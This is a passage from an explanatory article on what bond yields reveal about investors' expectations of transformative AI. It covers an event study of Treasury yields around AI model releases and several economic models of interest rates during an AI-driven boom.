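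Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this was luck by repeating the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance would produce a change this large about 4 percent of the time. With 30 days, it would do so 13 percent of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

They then split the releases by whether Metaculus users' median date for general AI moved earlier or later afterward. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier. This makes the fall harder to attribute to chance, though more than half of the releases were in 2025 and their windows overlap. Oddly, the stock prices of Nvidia and the S&P 500 companies showed no lasting unusual movement.

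Under the interest-rate formula, the results would mean that good AI news makes investors expect slower growth or a lower risk of extinction. If slower growth were the whole explanation, the 30 releases together would have lowered expected annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, nearly the normal US growth rate per person. Andrews and Farboodi find the size surprising and consider other explanations. In a follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Bond traders do seem to react to AI, whatever explains the difference between open and closed models.

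### Why interest rates could stay low in a boom

The people who buy safe bonds may not be the people who get rich. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The gains go to owners of stocks and other risky assets, while people who live on wages expect to earn less and so save more. The formula still works if g is the growth that bond buyers expect in their own consumption. With impatience of 1 percent and σ at 1, a bond buyer who expects to consume 1 percent less each year will accept an interest rate of zero. Owners who get richer may also save much of their gains, which would lower rates further.

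Risk has a similar effect, because people who are unsure whether the boom will come want savings that keep their value if it doesn't. Chow and colleagues account for this by subtracting the variance of growth, divided by 2σ², from the interest rate. Ordinary uncertainty lowers the rate far too little to offset the effect of a boom that investors confidently expect. With σ at 1 and average growth of 15 percent, growth would have to vary by about 50 percentage points a year to bring the rate down to 2.7 percent.

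A rare but enormous boom is much harder to detect from interest rates. Wachter and Wachter consider an economy that consists entirely of AI and has a 4 percent chance each year that consumption almost doubles. This chance adds about 3.7 percentage points to average growth. But if people are fairly averse to risk, the safe interest rate rises only from 3.6 to 4.2 percent, because the boom doesn't come in most years and people save for those years.

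Faster growth could also lower yields by making government debt safer, because tax revenue grows with the economy while much of government spending doesn't. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully took it into account. Wachter and Wachter think an extra 2 points of growth might offset only 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in yields. Per point of growth, the first estimate is at least 35 times as large as the second. The second is more plausible because the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the model releases.

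Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing." If AI leads to new products, people may keep valuing extra money as they get richer. Someone who expects a drug that slows aging to go on sale in 2035 has good reason to save for it now. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, though fear of extinction would still raise rates.

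Traders may also be wrong. A trader who is sure of the boom can borrow a ten-year bond and sell it, planning to buy it back for less. If yields rose from 3 to 10.7 percent, the bond would lose about half its value. But yields might not rise until growth accelerates, and for four years the trader would have to endure every other change in yields and clients who want their money back. Aschenbrenner's fund ran into similar trouble with its bet on AI stocks.
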